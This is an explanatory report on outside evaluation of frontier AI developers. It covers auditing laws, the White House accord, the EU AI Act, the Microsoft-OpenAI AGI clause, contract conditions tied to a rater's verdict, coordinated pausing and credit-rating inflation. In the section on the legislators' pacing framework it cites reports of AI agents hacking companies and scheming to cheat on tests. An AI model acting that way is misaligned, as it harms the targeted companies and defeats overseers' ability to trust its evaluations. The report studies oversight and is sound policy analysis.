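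The law establishes a way to recognise third-party evaluators of AI, though Sen. McNerney's office describes it more grandly as a "landmark law" establishing independent, third-party evaluations. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told CIO Dive that the law was a first step towards a system with more required or expected audits, which seems about right.

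Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, the same day. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029, and from then on nobody may sell or conduct the audits the law covers without registering. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it. An auditor who breaks the rules can lose their registration and be referred to the attorney general. The law places these duties on auditors, not developers.

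Virginia similarly narrowed its bill within a single session. The January draft of the Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026) would have had a state agency license verifiers, each for particular risks. A verifier would have lost its licence if a model it had approved caused material harm of the kind it was supposed to prevent, unless the agency let it correct the problem. Few of these texts try to penalize assessors for such failures. The draft did not require developers to use a verifier and, unlike California's original bill, did not protect them from lawsuits. According to DLA Piper, the enacted version directs officials to study whether such a system would work.

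### The promises made to the White House

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers. A company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator also checks the monitoring, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the problems are fixed.

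The outside auditor here is asked whether a company's controls work, which is much closer to what the C clause needs than the Illinois question of whether the company followed its own document. But the four layers end with the company's board, and none of them has the company publish what the auditor found. The accord also creates no legal requirement. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method, and leaves the companies to meet regularly and work out standards.

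On 3 December officials met the companies, with SpaceX attending for xAI, which it owns. According to CNA (2026), the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have a board committee review their compliance by the January date. The auditor will therefore start work up to a month before there is a minimum standard to audit against, which is awkward, but the companies will still have an auditor a year before Illinois requires one.

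Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether the companies keep these promises. Wang and colleagues could score the 2023 White House pledges only because companies had published documents about them. Researchers could not do the same with a confidential report to a board committee.

The federal government also assesses models itself. Under agreements with developers, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, has completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which is better access than any index publisher gets. The agreements support voluntary product improvements, so a bad result does not oblige a developer to do anything. Outsiders also cannot always see the criteria. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation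 framework* that the White House had no plans in August to publish the framework for evaluating models that it had just reviewed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others.

### Who could stop a release?

Among the laws in force, the European Union's AI Act comes closest to the C clause. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, 500 times the Illinois maximum for a repeat violation.

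Outside assessors contribute to that decision. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary rulebook that developers can follow to show compliance with the act. In addition to running its own tests, a signatory must have independent evaluators test its riskiest models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or a proper search finds nobody qualified. The developer picks the evaluators and reports to the Commission's AI Office. Separately, a panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a formal alert about a model, after which the Commission may open its own evaluation. An evaluator's report or a panel's alert can start the process, but the Commission decides whether to act against the model.

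In the United States, the most prominent call for a power to block releases has come from a developer. In a June 2026 essay, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes at length, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed regulating the most capable models like aircraft. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If a model fell short of high safety standards, the authorities would block or reverse its release. In an essay of 30 November, he proposed testers who could also block training.

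Anthropic's more detailed proposals are milder. The policy framework it released alongside the June essay would require developers to engage an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the company's most capable models and publish a review. It could publicly disagree with the company's risk estimate and, apart from keeping secrets, would be largely free to publish what it liked. This duty to publish is stronger than the one in Illinois, because the evaluator writes for the public and the developer does not decide which criticisms appear. But under the framework's section on evaluators, they can publish but cannot halt anything. OpenAI's framework of the same month also gives its evaluator no power to block a release, although OpenAI said publicly in September that it would prefer a federal requirement for independent assessment to a patchwork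 of state ones.

In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would let the government block a model only by persuading a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. Few cases seem likely to meet that test, since Anthropic could not settle whether its own model posed a high biological risk, and a government lawyer would have to reach a firmer conclusion quickly and with less access.

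The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan in June 2026, takes a middle course. It would have the federal Center license IVOs and require large developers to retain one twice a year. The IVO would check compliance and also assess whether the developer's framework and safeguards were adequate, which Illinois leaves out. Its results would go to the Center, which could refer a case to the attorney general for enforcement. The bill was still a discussion draft in late July. The Illinois act lets a developer satisfy the state by complying with an equivalent federal law that state officials have designated. If Congress passed a similar bill and those officials designated it, a developer using this option would also violate the Illinois act if it failed the federal standard.

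Putting an official or a judge between the finding and the ban makes sense because a rater's verdict near a threshold can be close to a coin toss, as with Google DeepMind's 2.01. A regulator can look at the margin and ask for more evidence before stopping a product. But this takes time, and by the time the official decides, the model may have been on sale for months and its successor may be in training.

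| Instrument | Who assesses | Who chooses and pays | What the verdict is | What follows from a bad one | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois act (signed; audits from 2028) | Independent auditor | Developer | Whether it substantially complied with the act | Publication, with redactions | Attorney general, for breaches and not for the verdict |
| California SB 53 (in force) | No required outsider | n/a | n/a | n/a | Attorney general, if the developer breaks its framework |
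| SB 813, March 2025 version (abandoned) | Private certifier | Developer | Certified or not | Loss of protection from injury suits | Courts |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 (signed) | Recognised or registered auditor; voluntary | Company assessed may pay | Audit to a state-identified standard | Possible evidence in a lawsuit | Courts; the state disciplines auditors |
| Virginia SB 384 (enacted) | Nobody yet; officials study the idea | n/a | n/a | n/a | n/a |
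| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (in force; Code voluntary) | Independent evaluators; scientific panel | Developer picks the evaluators | Evaluation of systemic risk, or an alert | Commission may restrict or recall the model | European Commission |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | External auditor | Developer | Whether controls work | Report to a board committee | Nobody outside the company |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Federally licensed IVO | Developer retains it | Compliance and adequacy | Possible referral for enforcement | Federal attorney general |
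| Anthropic's June framework (proposal) | Independent evaluator | Developer, or pooled funds | Public review of the risk report | Publication | Unclear |
| Amodei's June essay (proposal) | Qualified third party | Unclear | Whether a model meets safety standards | Release blocked or reversed | An agency modelled on the aviation regulator |

### Writing the C clause into a framework

A developer could give the C clause some legal force without waiting for any of these proposals. Suppose D promised in its published framework not to release a more capable model while R graded it below C. The promise would fit there, because the frameworks are meant to explain how a developer uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risk and what it does about the results. California's law would require D to keep the promise now, and Illinois's would from 2028. The attorney general would only have to show R's grade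 and the release date, which is far easier than proving that D had managed a catastrophic risk badly.

But D still controls the text. In Illinois a developer may change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. D could delete the promise, release the model the next day and take most of a month to explain. Developers, including Anthropic, revise these documents often enough that one more change might attract little notice. If D left the promise in place and ignored it, the first fine could not exceed $1 million. A customer who had the same promise in a signed contract could refuse to let D delete it.

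## Can a contract depend on an outsider's verdict about AI?

From 2019 to April 2026, a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI made valuable rights depend on whether OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that does most paid work better than people. For the last six months of that period, an outside panel had to confirm the answer. This arrangement is the closest prominent case to a rating trigger in an AI contract, although the panel would have judged how capable OpenAI's systems were, not how safely the company behaved.

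### The AGI clause

In 2019 OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. The contract defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", almost the same words as OpenAI's public charter. OpenAI's six-member nonprofit board would decide when the company had attained AGI, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six-member board will decide when we've attained AGI*, and Microsoft's licences would not cover it. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported that the clause was meant to keep a potentially very powerful technology out of commercial use.

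The definition was hard to apply. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* questioned what "most" means and whether anyone could measure it before a system was at work in the real economy. The companies seem to have tried a numerical threshold instead. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, recounts a December 2024 report in The Information about an undisclosed 2023 agreement. Under that agreement, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. An accountant can check profits, but profits do not show that a system is autonomous, and judging whether a system is "able to generate" them still requires a forecast.

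By 2025 Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion and was using OpenAI's technology in products such as its Copilot assistant. A declaration of AGI would have let OpenAI limit Microsoft's access to later technology, and OODA Loop's *OpenAI, Microsoft Rift Hinges on How Smart AI Can Get* described Microsoft as fighting hard to prevent that. *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent* pointed out that the possibility of a declaration gave OpenAI leverage in renegotiating the contract, even if its board never made one.

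Under the new agreement of October 2025, the board no longer had the final decision. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel had to verify the declaration. Much depended on the panel's verdict under the terms that OpenAI (2025) published.

| Term | If OpenAI declared AGI and the panel agreed | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Ended | Continued |
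| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Ended | Lasted until 2030 |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights, including sole hosting of OpenAI's programming interface | Ended | Continued |
| Microsoft's licence to use OpenAI's models and products | Ran to 2032 | Ran to 2032 |

The revenue share was 20 percent, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, so OpenAI owed Microsoft $2 billion on each $10 billion of revenue it covered. This gave OpenAI a strong reason to want the panel to say yes, and Microsoft a strong reason to want it to say no. A declaration would have helped Microsoft in only one way, by lifting limits on the computing power it could use if it built its own AGI with OpenAI's technology. The last row of the table mattered more to Microsoft. Under the older terms it stood to lose its licence to the most valuable models, but under the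 new terms it would keep that licence whatever the panel decided.

The panel could stop a premature declaration of AGI, but it had no power to act until OpenAI made a declaration. If OpenAI had built AGI but kept quiet because it valued Microsoft's goodwill more than an early exit, nobody could have made the panel meet. That suited Microsoft, which would lose money only from a premature declaration. A safety clause needs to protect against undeclared breaches, because its main danger is a developer that crosses the threshold without saying so.

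Outsiders knew very little about how the panel would work. The Decoder noted soon after the announcement that the companies had given no clear definition of AGI, no criteria and no indication of who would sit on the panel. In February 2026 the companies said that the definition and the process were unchanged, but explained neither. The text of the 2019 contract became public only in May 2026, after the clause had gone, as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive (Lopatto and Field, 2026).

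The AGI clause ended on 27 April 2026. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would run through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and that Microsoft's licence would no longer be exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the clause was over. Amazon had said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and Microsoft had hinted that it might dispute Amazon's deal before letting the matter drop. Once Microsoft gave up exclusivity, a verdict that OpenAI had reached AGI would have changed much less.

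OpenAI never announced a declaration of AGI, so the clause's removal is no evidence about whether experts could have judged AGI fairly. It does suggest that, with billions of dollars at stake, both companies preferred a fixed date and a cap to a verdict that neither could predict. Because the contract was theirs, they could remove the clause without the public's consent, even if it was meant to protect the public from the commercial use of AGI. Musk's complaint, summarised in *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal* (legalpdf, 2024), had asked a court to rule on whether GPT-4 and later models were already AGI and so outside Microsoft's licence, which would have made a judge the rater.

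### Conditions and promises

Courts have long dealt with contracts that depend on an outsider's verdict, mostly in the building trade. The usual American starting point is the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of judge-made rules that courts often follow but do not have to. Open Casebook's *Breach*, a law-school text, reproduces most of the relevant sections.

Section 224 of the Restatement defines a condition as an event, not certain to happen, that must happen before a duty becomes due. A promise, by contrast, commits a party to something. Under section 225, if the event doesn't happen, the party whose duty depended on it need not perform, but nobody has broken the contract unless somebody also promised that the event would occur. In one of the Restatement's examples, a merchant agrees to pay for shipping on condition that the ship sails straight to Portsmouth. If the ship stops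 on the way, the merchant owes no freight, but he can sue the shipowner only if the shipowner also promised to sail there directly.

A drafter could therefore put the C clause into a contract between D and a customer, say a bank that runs its services on D's models, in several ways:

- Release ban: the C clause as it stands, which holds back a more capable model until the grade recovers.
- Payment term: "The customer shall pay for each month in which R grades D at C or better."
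- Guarantee: "D shall keep a grade of C or better from R."

Under the release ban, a bad grade is the condition that triggers D's duty not to release a model, and D is in breach only if it then releases one. In a close parallel from the Restatement, a doctor who leaves a partnership may not practise within 25 miles if the partnership's committee asks him to stay and he refuses. Under the payment term, the customer may stop paying after a bad grade but has no claim for damages. Under the guarantee, a bad grade itself puts D in breach, even if D did everything it could to earn a better one.

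The payment term is easier to enforce than the other two because a customer who can withhold payment does not need to sue anyone. As the casebook remarks at the start of its chapter, "Self-help is typically vastly cheaper than a lawsuit". The customer also does not have to prove damages. If D breaks the release ban, the bank has to show what it lost because D sold a more capable model to other people, and often it will have lost nothing. The bank could ask a court to order D to stop, but courts generally award money unless money is inadequate. The drawback of the payment term is that D loses only one customer's fees, which may be small next to the profit from a release.

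If the payment term were ambiguous, D would probably get the benefit of the doubt, because under section 227 courts should prefer the reading that reduces the risk that a party loses its payment after doing the work. Clear wording has the opposite effect. In Oppenheimer v. Oppenheim (1995), New York's highest court considered an agreement that there would be no sublease unless one firm delivered the landlord's written consent by a deadline. The firm's lawyer telephoned on the last day to say that the landlord had consented, and the document arrived 23 days later. A jury awarded the firm $1.2 million, finding that it had substantially performed. The court reversed because the doctrine of substantial performance did not apply to such an explicit condition.

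A court that followed this approach would not treat 1.99 as close enough to a C. But Section 229 gives judges some room to excuse a condition when one party would lose far more from its enforcement than the condition was worth to the other, unless the condition was a material part of the bargain. Its example is a builder who installs pipe of the wrong brand but identical quality. D could argue that a hundredth of a grade point matters no more than the pipe's brand. The customer would reply that it paid for a threshold, and customers who write a threshold into a contract usually intend it to be binding.

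### When an outsider's verdict binds

Building contracts often make payment depend on an architect's certificate that the work is satisfactory. The Supreme Court enforced a similar term in United States v. Robeson, which Federal Reporter identifies as the Court's first case on the subject. The government had hired a ship and agreed to pay on a certificate from the officer commanding the men on board, and the shipowner could not recover for services the certificate did not cover.

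The Restatement's examples under section 227 show how far such a verdict binds. Suppose a contractor repairs a building and the architect refuses to certify the work, explaining why he is dissatisfied, though other experts think the work is fine. The contractor gets nothing if the architect's dissatisfaction is honest, even if it is unreasonable. The contractor can recover if the architect admits that he is satisfied but still withholds the certificate. He can also recover if the architect ought reasonably to have been satisfied but either made a gross mistake about the facts or never inspected the work properly and gave no reasons.

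In *Express Provision For Approval Of Architect Or Engineer As Condition*, part of an early twentieth-century treatise, Page similarly writes that an architect's or engineer's certificate is conclusive unless there is fraud, bad faith, collusion, evident mistake or waiver. In *Mistake On Part Of Architect Or Engineer*, another part of the treatise, Page adds that a contractor cannot avoid the certificate's effect by showing that the court or jury would have judged the work differently.

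Many modern contracts use a similar device called expert determination. The parties name an expert to decide one question, such as the value of a company's shares, and agree to accept the answer unless there is fraud or "manifest error", meaning a mistake too obvious to defend.

All of this would apply to the C clause, mostly to D's disadvantage. If Anthropic had signed a contract that depended on Guidelight's grade, it could not escape a bad grade by pointing to its first place in the Safety Index. D could have a grade set aside if R's staff added up the area scores wrongly and published 1.91 when D had earned 2.01. But D would be bound by the grade if one reviewer marked it down because she thought its containment plan was thin, however many specialists disagreed with her.

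Contract law thus protects D from a dishonest or careless rater, but the parties bear the risk of an honest rater's ordinary errors, because a judge who follows these rules will not ask whether the grade was right. The parties have to deal with accuracy when they choose the rater and set the threshold.

A rater must also make up its own mind. According to *Excuses For Not Obtaining Approval Fraudulent And Arbitrary Action*, in Page's treatise, an architect who withholds a certificate solely on the owner's orders has not exercised judgement, so his refusal binds nobody. In another example from the same passage, a contract required two architects to agree that work was late, and the order to stop work was invalid because one of them relied entirely on what the other told him. An expert panel that copied its chair's grades might have the same problem, but reviewers who share a file of evidence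 and reach their own conclusions should avoid it.

Some AI promises, such as Anthropic's remaining promises to delay, let the party that made them judge whether the condition has been met. Before the panel existed, OpenAI's board alone would have declared AGI. Under Section 228 of the Restatement, courts prefer to ask whether a reasonable person in that party's position would be satisfied, if that test is practicable. Otherwise, the party's own opinion is enough if it is honest. A judge might well have found no workable standard for what a reasonable board would call AGI, and Microsoft would then have had to prove bad faith to challenge the board's decision.

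### If the rater closes, changes or cannot get in

Suppose R shuts down before it has ever graded D below C. Under section 225, a duty ends when its condition can no longer occur, so the release ban lapses. Under the payment term, however, D would be working for a customer who owes it nothing, unless a court excuses the missing grade. If R instead closes just after giving D a C-, the contract provides no end to the release ban, because R can no longer raise the grade. A court would probably fill that gap with a reasonable end point, but D might wait a long time for the ruling.

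D could not substitute a good grade from another rater. In one of the Restatement's examples, a buyer must go through with a house purchase only if he can get a mortgage from a named bank. If the bank turns him down and the seller offers a loan on the same terms, the buyer may still walk away, because the contract named the bank. The same difficulty arises if a developer drops off R's list of companies, as DeepSeek nearly did. The contract needs to name a successor to R, or at least a way to choose one.

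It is harder to say what happens when R changes its method. *On Whom Determination Of Performance Is Binding*, also from Page's treatise, states that neither an engineer who has given a certificate nor his successor can reconsider it. By the same rule, R could not lower D's published C to a C- after a rival complained, though it could presumably correct an evident slip, such as the Safety Index's stray C+ for OpenAI. But an engineer's approval of a quarry did not stop a later engineer from rejecting stone that came out of it. By analogy, last year's grade would not stop R from marking D down this year, and the usual grounds for escape do not cover a rater that honestly adds new indicators. D would probably have to accept the new method unless the contract fixed the version. Fixing the version would require someone willing to keep applying the old method, which would miss any risks the rater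 has since learned to look for.

The rules are strongest where a party interferes with the verdict. Under section 245, if a party's own breach contributes materially to the failure of a condition of its duty, the condition no longer matters and the duty becomes due anyway. In the Restatement's example, an owner who persuades the architect to refuse the certificate must pay the contractor without it. For the C clause, suppose R is an evaluator that must test D's models, and D breaches the contract by refusing it access. R cannot issue a bad grade, so under the clause's plain wording D may release any model, but under section 245 the customer can treat the bad grade as given.

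D, rather than the customer, has the burden of proof. It has to show that it would have earned at least a C anyway, which is difficult for a company that has just refused to let anybody evaluate it. If OpenAI had declared AGI and Microsoft had refused to help set up the panel, OpenAI could have made the same kind of argument. Section 230 has a similar rule for events that end a duty, so the release ban would still bind D if its grade recovered because D had acted in bad faith.

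But section 245 applies only if the interference breaches the contract or the general duty of good faith, so a customer cannot complain about a refusal that the contract allowed. If the contract doesn't address cooperation, the two sides will have to argue about how much good faith requires, and it may well not require a company to fill in a voluntary survey. The contract should therefore say what R may see, how soon, and that a refusal counts as a grade below C. The rule also requires proof of interference. Bribery qualifies, but D could choose a friendly evaluator or pay it well without breaching the contract.

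### One auditor for several developers

A contract between D and one customer leaves D's competitors free to carry on. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone because its own competitors could carry on. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a scheme in which several developers would stop after a dangerous finding about one developer's model. It describes four versions, from voluntary pausing under public pressure to a legal requirement.

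In the version they considered particularly promising, every participating developer signs a contract with the same auditor, who tests all their frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security holes or helping to develop biological weapons. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, and the auditor tells the other developers. They must stop developing and deploying similar models, restrict access to those already on sale, and hold back related research. Nobody may resume until the auditor agrees. In 2023, only ARC Evals, now called METR, seemed able to do the job.

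This rating trigger reaches much further than the C clause, because D may have to stop after a verdict on a model it did not build. Alaga and Schuett left the hardest terms undefined, namely how dangerous a result has to be and how alike two models must be to count as similar. They argued that the threshold should be high because a pause is intrusive, but that missing a dangerous model would defeat the purpose. In a survey they cite, 93 percent of 51 experts agreed that developers should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities, though it is easier to agree when "sufficiently" is undefined. They also acknowledged that there was no empirical evidence for the scheme's benefits.

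A shared trigger gives developers a new reason to manipulate it. A leading company could dishonestly set off a pause to delay its rivals, and if developers used different auditors, a company that had fallen behind might do the same to catch up. With a single auditor, the dishonest company would have to mislead or corrupt that auditor. The rules on fraud and collusion should then release the other developers, but they would first have to uncover the scheme, and they would already have lost time.

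Competition law is the scheme's main legal obstacle. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act and Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty both restrict agreements between competitors that harm competition, and an agreement to stop developing products looks like one. Alaga and Schuett warned that American courts may not accept public safety as a defence. They said they were not antitrust experts, but hoped to avoid the problem by having each developer deal only with the auditor, so that competitors make no agreement with each other. This may not work, because American courts can find an unlawful agreement among competitors who deal through a common intermediary, as they did with Apple and the book publishers it signed up for its e-book store. Developers that each accept the auditor's terms because the others have done so would be in a similar position, and would probably want a formal exemption first.

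Routing everything through the auditor also weakens enforcement. If D ignores a finding about a competitor's model, it breaches its contract with the auditor. Only the auditor has an obvious right to sue, but it has lost almost nothing and is paid by D. Alaga and Schuett suggested revenue-linked penalties large enough to make a breach too expensive. American courts may refuse to enforce them because, under section 356 of the Restatement, a sum fixed in advance is an unenforceable penalty if it is unreasonably large compared with the loss.

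The developers that did pause are the ones with a real loss. In another of the four versions, the developers sign one agreement among themselves, an auditor tests the models, and each developer can claim penalties from any other that breaks the agreement. Competitors would watch each other closely and have strong reason to sue, but this version is also the most exposed to competition law. Each developer's separate contract with the auditor could instead name the other developers as beneficiaries with a right to sue, but the contracts would then look more like the single agreement they were designed to avoid.

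### The call for a pacing framework

Five state legislators revived the idea on 3 September 2026 in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). The signatories, the lead sponsors of the AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California, called on all frontier developers to set up a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework immediately. They cited recent reports of AI agents hacking companies and scheming to cheat on tests, and argued that coordinated pacing was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe. They did not offer the framework as a substitute for legislation, but expected AI to move faster than governments could.

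The one-page statement requires only that the developers negotiate the framework jointly and that third parties be able to verify it independently. It names no threshold, verifier or penalty. Checking whether a company has kept to an agreed pace, such as a limit on the computing power it uses for training, would be much easier than judging whether a model is dangerous. Deciding when the arrangement should end would be difficult. The legislators want the developers to work together until progress on safety has "demonstrably surpassed" the pace of the race, a standard as loose as the definition of AGI, and every company in the framework would have a financial stake in the decision.

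Joint negotiation also exposes the developers to the antitrust problem that Alaga and Schuett tried to avoid, which the statement does not mention. Nobody could sue over the framework now, because there is no agreement to break. If the developers signed one as a contract, they could sue each other, but they could also agree to drop it, as Microsoft and OpenAI dropped theirs. If each developer copied the terms into its published safety framework, California's attorney general could enforce them under the law that Scott Wiener, one of the five signatories, had sponsored. That would last only until the company rewrote its framework.

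## What happened to credit ratings when contracts depended on them?

The AGI clause ended without a verdict, so it left no record of how a rater behaves when money depends on its answer. Credit markets do have such a record, because for decades lenders have written the grades of credit-rating agencies into loan contracts and governments have written them into financial rules. The agencies, mainly Standard & Poor's (S&P), Moody's and Fitch, judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Economists can see which borrowers repaid, so they can check how accurate the grades were and whether the agencies went easy on companies with a lot to lose.

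### How the clauses work

The mildest clauses change an interest rate. *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) reproduces the terms of a $2.25 billion credit line that Disney arranged in February 2005. Disney would pay 0.115 percentage points above a benchmark rate while S&P rated it AA- or better, 0.13 points at A+ or A, 0.14 at A-, and more at each lower step, up to 0.30 at BBB- or worse. If Disney had borrowed the full amount, a downgrade from A to A- would have cost it $225,000 a year, and one from A to BBB- about $3.8 million. Lenders like these terms because they are paid for extra risk without renegotiating each time the borrower weakens. Such loans became common in the early 1990s, and those priced only on credit ratings make up a market of about $900 billion.

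Harsher clauses require a company to put up cash as collateral if its rating falls below a set level, or treat the downgrade itself as a default, so that the lender can demand full repayment at once. *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (Manso, 2011) cites a 2002 Moody's survey in which 87.5 percent of firms reported some kind of rating trigger in their contracts.

The harsher clauses produce what the industry calls a cliff effect, in which a small change in a rating has a large consequence. The most important cliff lies between BBB-, the lowest "investment grade" rating, and the grades below it, which traders call junk. The C clause also has a cliff. D faces no penalty at 2.00 but cannot release its next model at 1.99, whereas under Disney's grid it would have paid a little more at each step down.

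Governments also attached legal consequences to rating thresholds. American regulators began restricting banks to investment-grade bonds in the 1930s, and in 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) created an official category for the agencies whose ratings counted. Mergers reduced that category from seven firms to three before the SEC admitted new ones. Slides published by Competition Policy International show a federal rule that barred some savings associations from buying corporate debt below investment grade alongside an agency's own warning that users "should not rely on any credit rating".

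Investors originally paid for ratings by subscription. Around 1970 the agencies began charging the borrowers instead, an arrangement known as issuer-pays. One common explanation is that photocopiers made it easy for investors to share a rating that only one of them had bought. Another is that the collapse of the Penn Central railway in 1970 frightened investors and made borrowers more eager to pay for ratings that would reassure them. Anyone selling AI safety grades for use in contracts would also face the problem of sharing, because both sides, and usually the public, would need to see the grade.

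### What a kind rating is worth

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2009) models the temptation raters face when issuers pay them. A rater examines a bond that is equally likely to be good or bad. A good bond never defaults, and a bad one defaults with probability *p*. The rater's analysis is right with probability *e*, so when it indicates a bad bond, the chance of default is *e* × *p*.

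The borrower pays the rating fee only if it likes the grade and publishes it. A rater whose analysis comes out badly can say so and earn no fee, or call the bond good and collect. Lying costs it something only if the bond defaults, when investors realise what it did and ignore its ratings from then on. So it inflates the grade when

> fee > *e* × *p* × the value of its future profits.

Suppose a rater's analysis is right 80 percent of the time, a bad bond defaults 25 percent of the time, and the rater's future profits are worth $5 million. The expected cost of lying is 0.8 × 0.25 × $5 million, or $1 million, so a $400,000 fee would not make lying worthwhile.

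The model has no rating trigger, but one is easy to add. In Herpfer and Maturana's sample of loans, the median cost of a downgrade was $520,000 a year, or $2.6 million over five years. To avoid that loss, a borrower could offer the rater another $600,000 or more, perhaps as consulting work, which would bring the rater's total past the $1 million at which lying becomes profitable. The borrower would still come out about $2 million ahead, and its lenders would bear the loss.

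The same calculation gives a much worse result for the C clause. If holding back a model would cost D $500 million, D could gain by spending up to that much on a better grade, which is 500 times what R expects to lose by giving one. For reputation alone to keep R honest, R's future profits would have to be worth $2.5 billion. No AI safety rater is anywhere near that large. Many take no fee from the companies they grade, but those companies can do them other favours.

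Bolton and colleagues also divide investors into sophisticated ones, who understand the rater's incentives, and naive ones, who take a grade at face value. Raters inflate grades more when more investors are naive, which the model links to booms. A rating clause has the same effect as a naive investor, because the contract applies the published grade whatever the parties think of it. A bank that suspects R of grading D too leniently can discount the grade in its own planning, but it still has to pay under the payment term.

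The agencies had little to fear before the 2008 financial crisis. Moody's operating margins exceeded 50 percent for six years, and the agencies won most lawsuits by arguing that ratings are free speech. The law-journal article *Ratings Reform* (2014) suggests that a gatekeeper in this position may knowingly trade some reputation for revenue, and that this may be the main lesson of the crisis. Internal emails that the SEC collected support that view. One analyst wrote that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". A manager explained that colleagues had opposed a change because they thought it would hurt business. In a 2008 survey by the CFA Institute, an association of finance professionals, 11 percent of 1,940 respondents said they had seen an agency change a rating under outside pressure.

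### Shopping among honest raters

Ratings can become inflated even if no rater lies. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) suppose that each agency gives an unbiased forecast and the borrower chooses which one to publish. The published ratings are then too high on average, because nobody sees the others. Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's, acknowledged in 2008 that a lot of rating shopping went on and that the market didn't know which agencies had seen a deal without getting the job.

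The C clause shows how large the effect can be. With a standard deviation of 0.15, the developer in the earlier example that merited 1.90 would pass about 25 percent of the time. If it could ask three equally good raters with independent errors and publish the best result, it would pass about 58 percent of the time. Its published score would average 2.03, even though all three raters were honest and unbiased.

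Shopping for ratings helps a developer only when raters disagree. If raters' scores had a standard deviation of 0.05, the same developer would pass 2 percent of the time with one rater and 7 percent with the best of three. Skreta and Veldkamp use this to explain the timing of ratings inflation. Borrowers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, but the agencies' forecasts diverged only when the assets became complicated. Today's AI raters seem to disagree at least as much as the agencies did over mortgage securities, since Anthropic came first in one ranking and joint last in another.

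More competition among raters does not necessarily help. In the model by Bolton and colleagues, two raters can leave investors worse off than one, because the borrower has more chances to get a good rating. They cite Becker and Milbourn, who found that as Fitch gained market share in corporate bonds, ratings became more favorable to borrowers and less informative.

*Rating agencies in the face of regulation* (Opp, Opp and Harris, 2013) describes another way rules can distort ratings. An investor may want a highly rated bond because the rating is informative, or because a rule favours it, for instance by letting a bank hold less capital against it. If the rule's advantage is small, the rater still makes its money by finding out which bonds are good. If the advantage is large enough, investors will pay for a high rating on a bond they know to be mediocre, and the rater earns more by simply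 giving high ratings than by paying for analysis. In the paper's model, such rules always increase the volume of highly rated securities, but the ratings may become more or less informative.

Changing who pays the rater would probably not be enough to prevent inflated ratings. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Fazeli thinks it was serving investors who wanted the extra income without the extra capital requirement. The bank in the C clause could have a similar motive. It signed the clause for protection, but if it wants D's next model, it too would like R to give D a C.

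### Downgrades that bring down the borrower

In Manso's model, the rater only wants to be accurate, but this is difficult because its grade changes the outcome it is trying to predict.

When a loan's interest rate depends on the borrower's credit rating, the rating can cause the outcome it predicts. Suppose a company owes $100 million, earns $8 million a year, and pays 5 percent interest with a good rating or 9 percent with a bad one. If the rater expects the company to survive and gives it a good rating, interest is $5 million a year and the company survives. If the rater expects it to fail and gives it a bad rating, interest is $9 million a year, more than the company earns, and it eventually fails.

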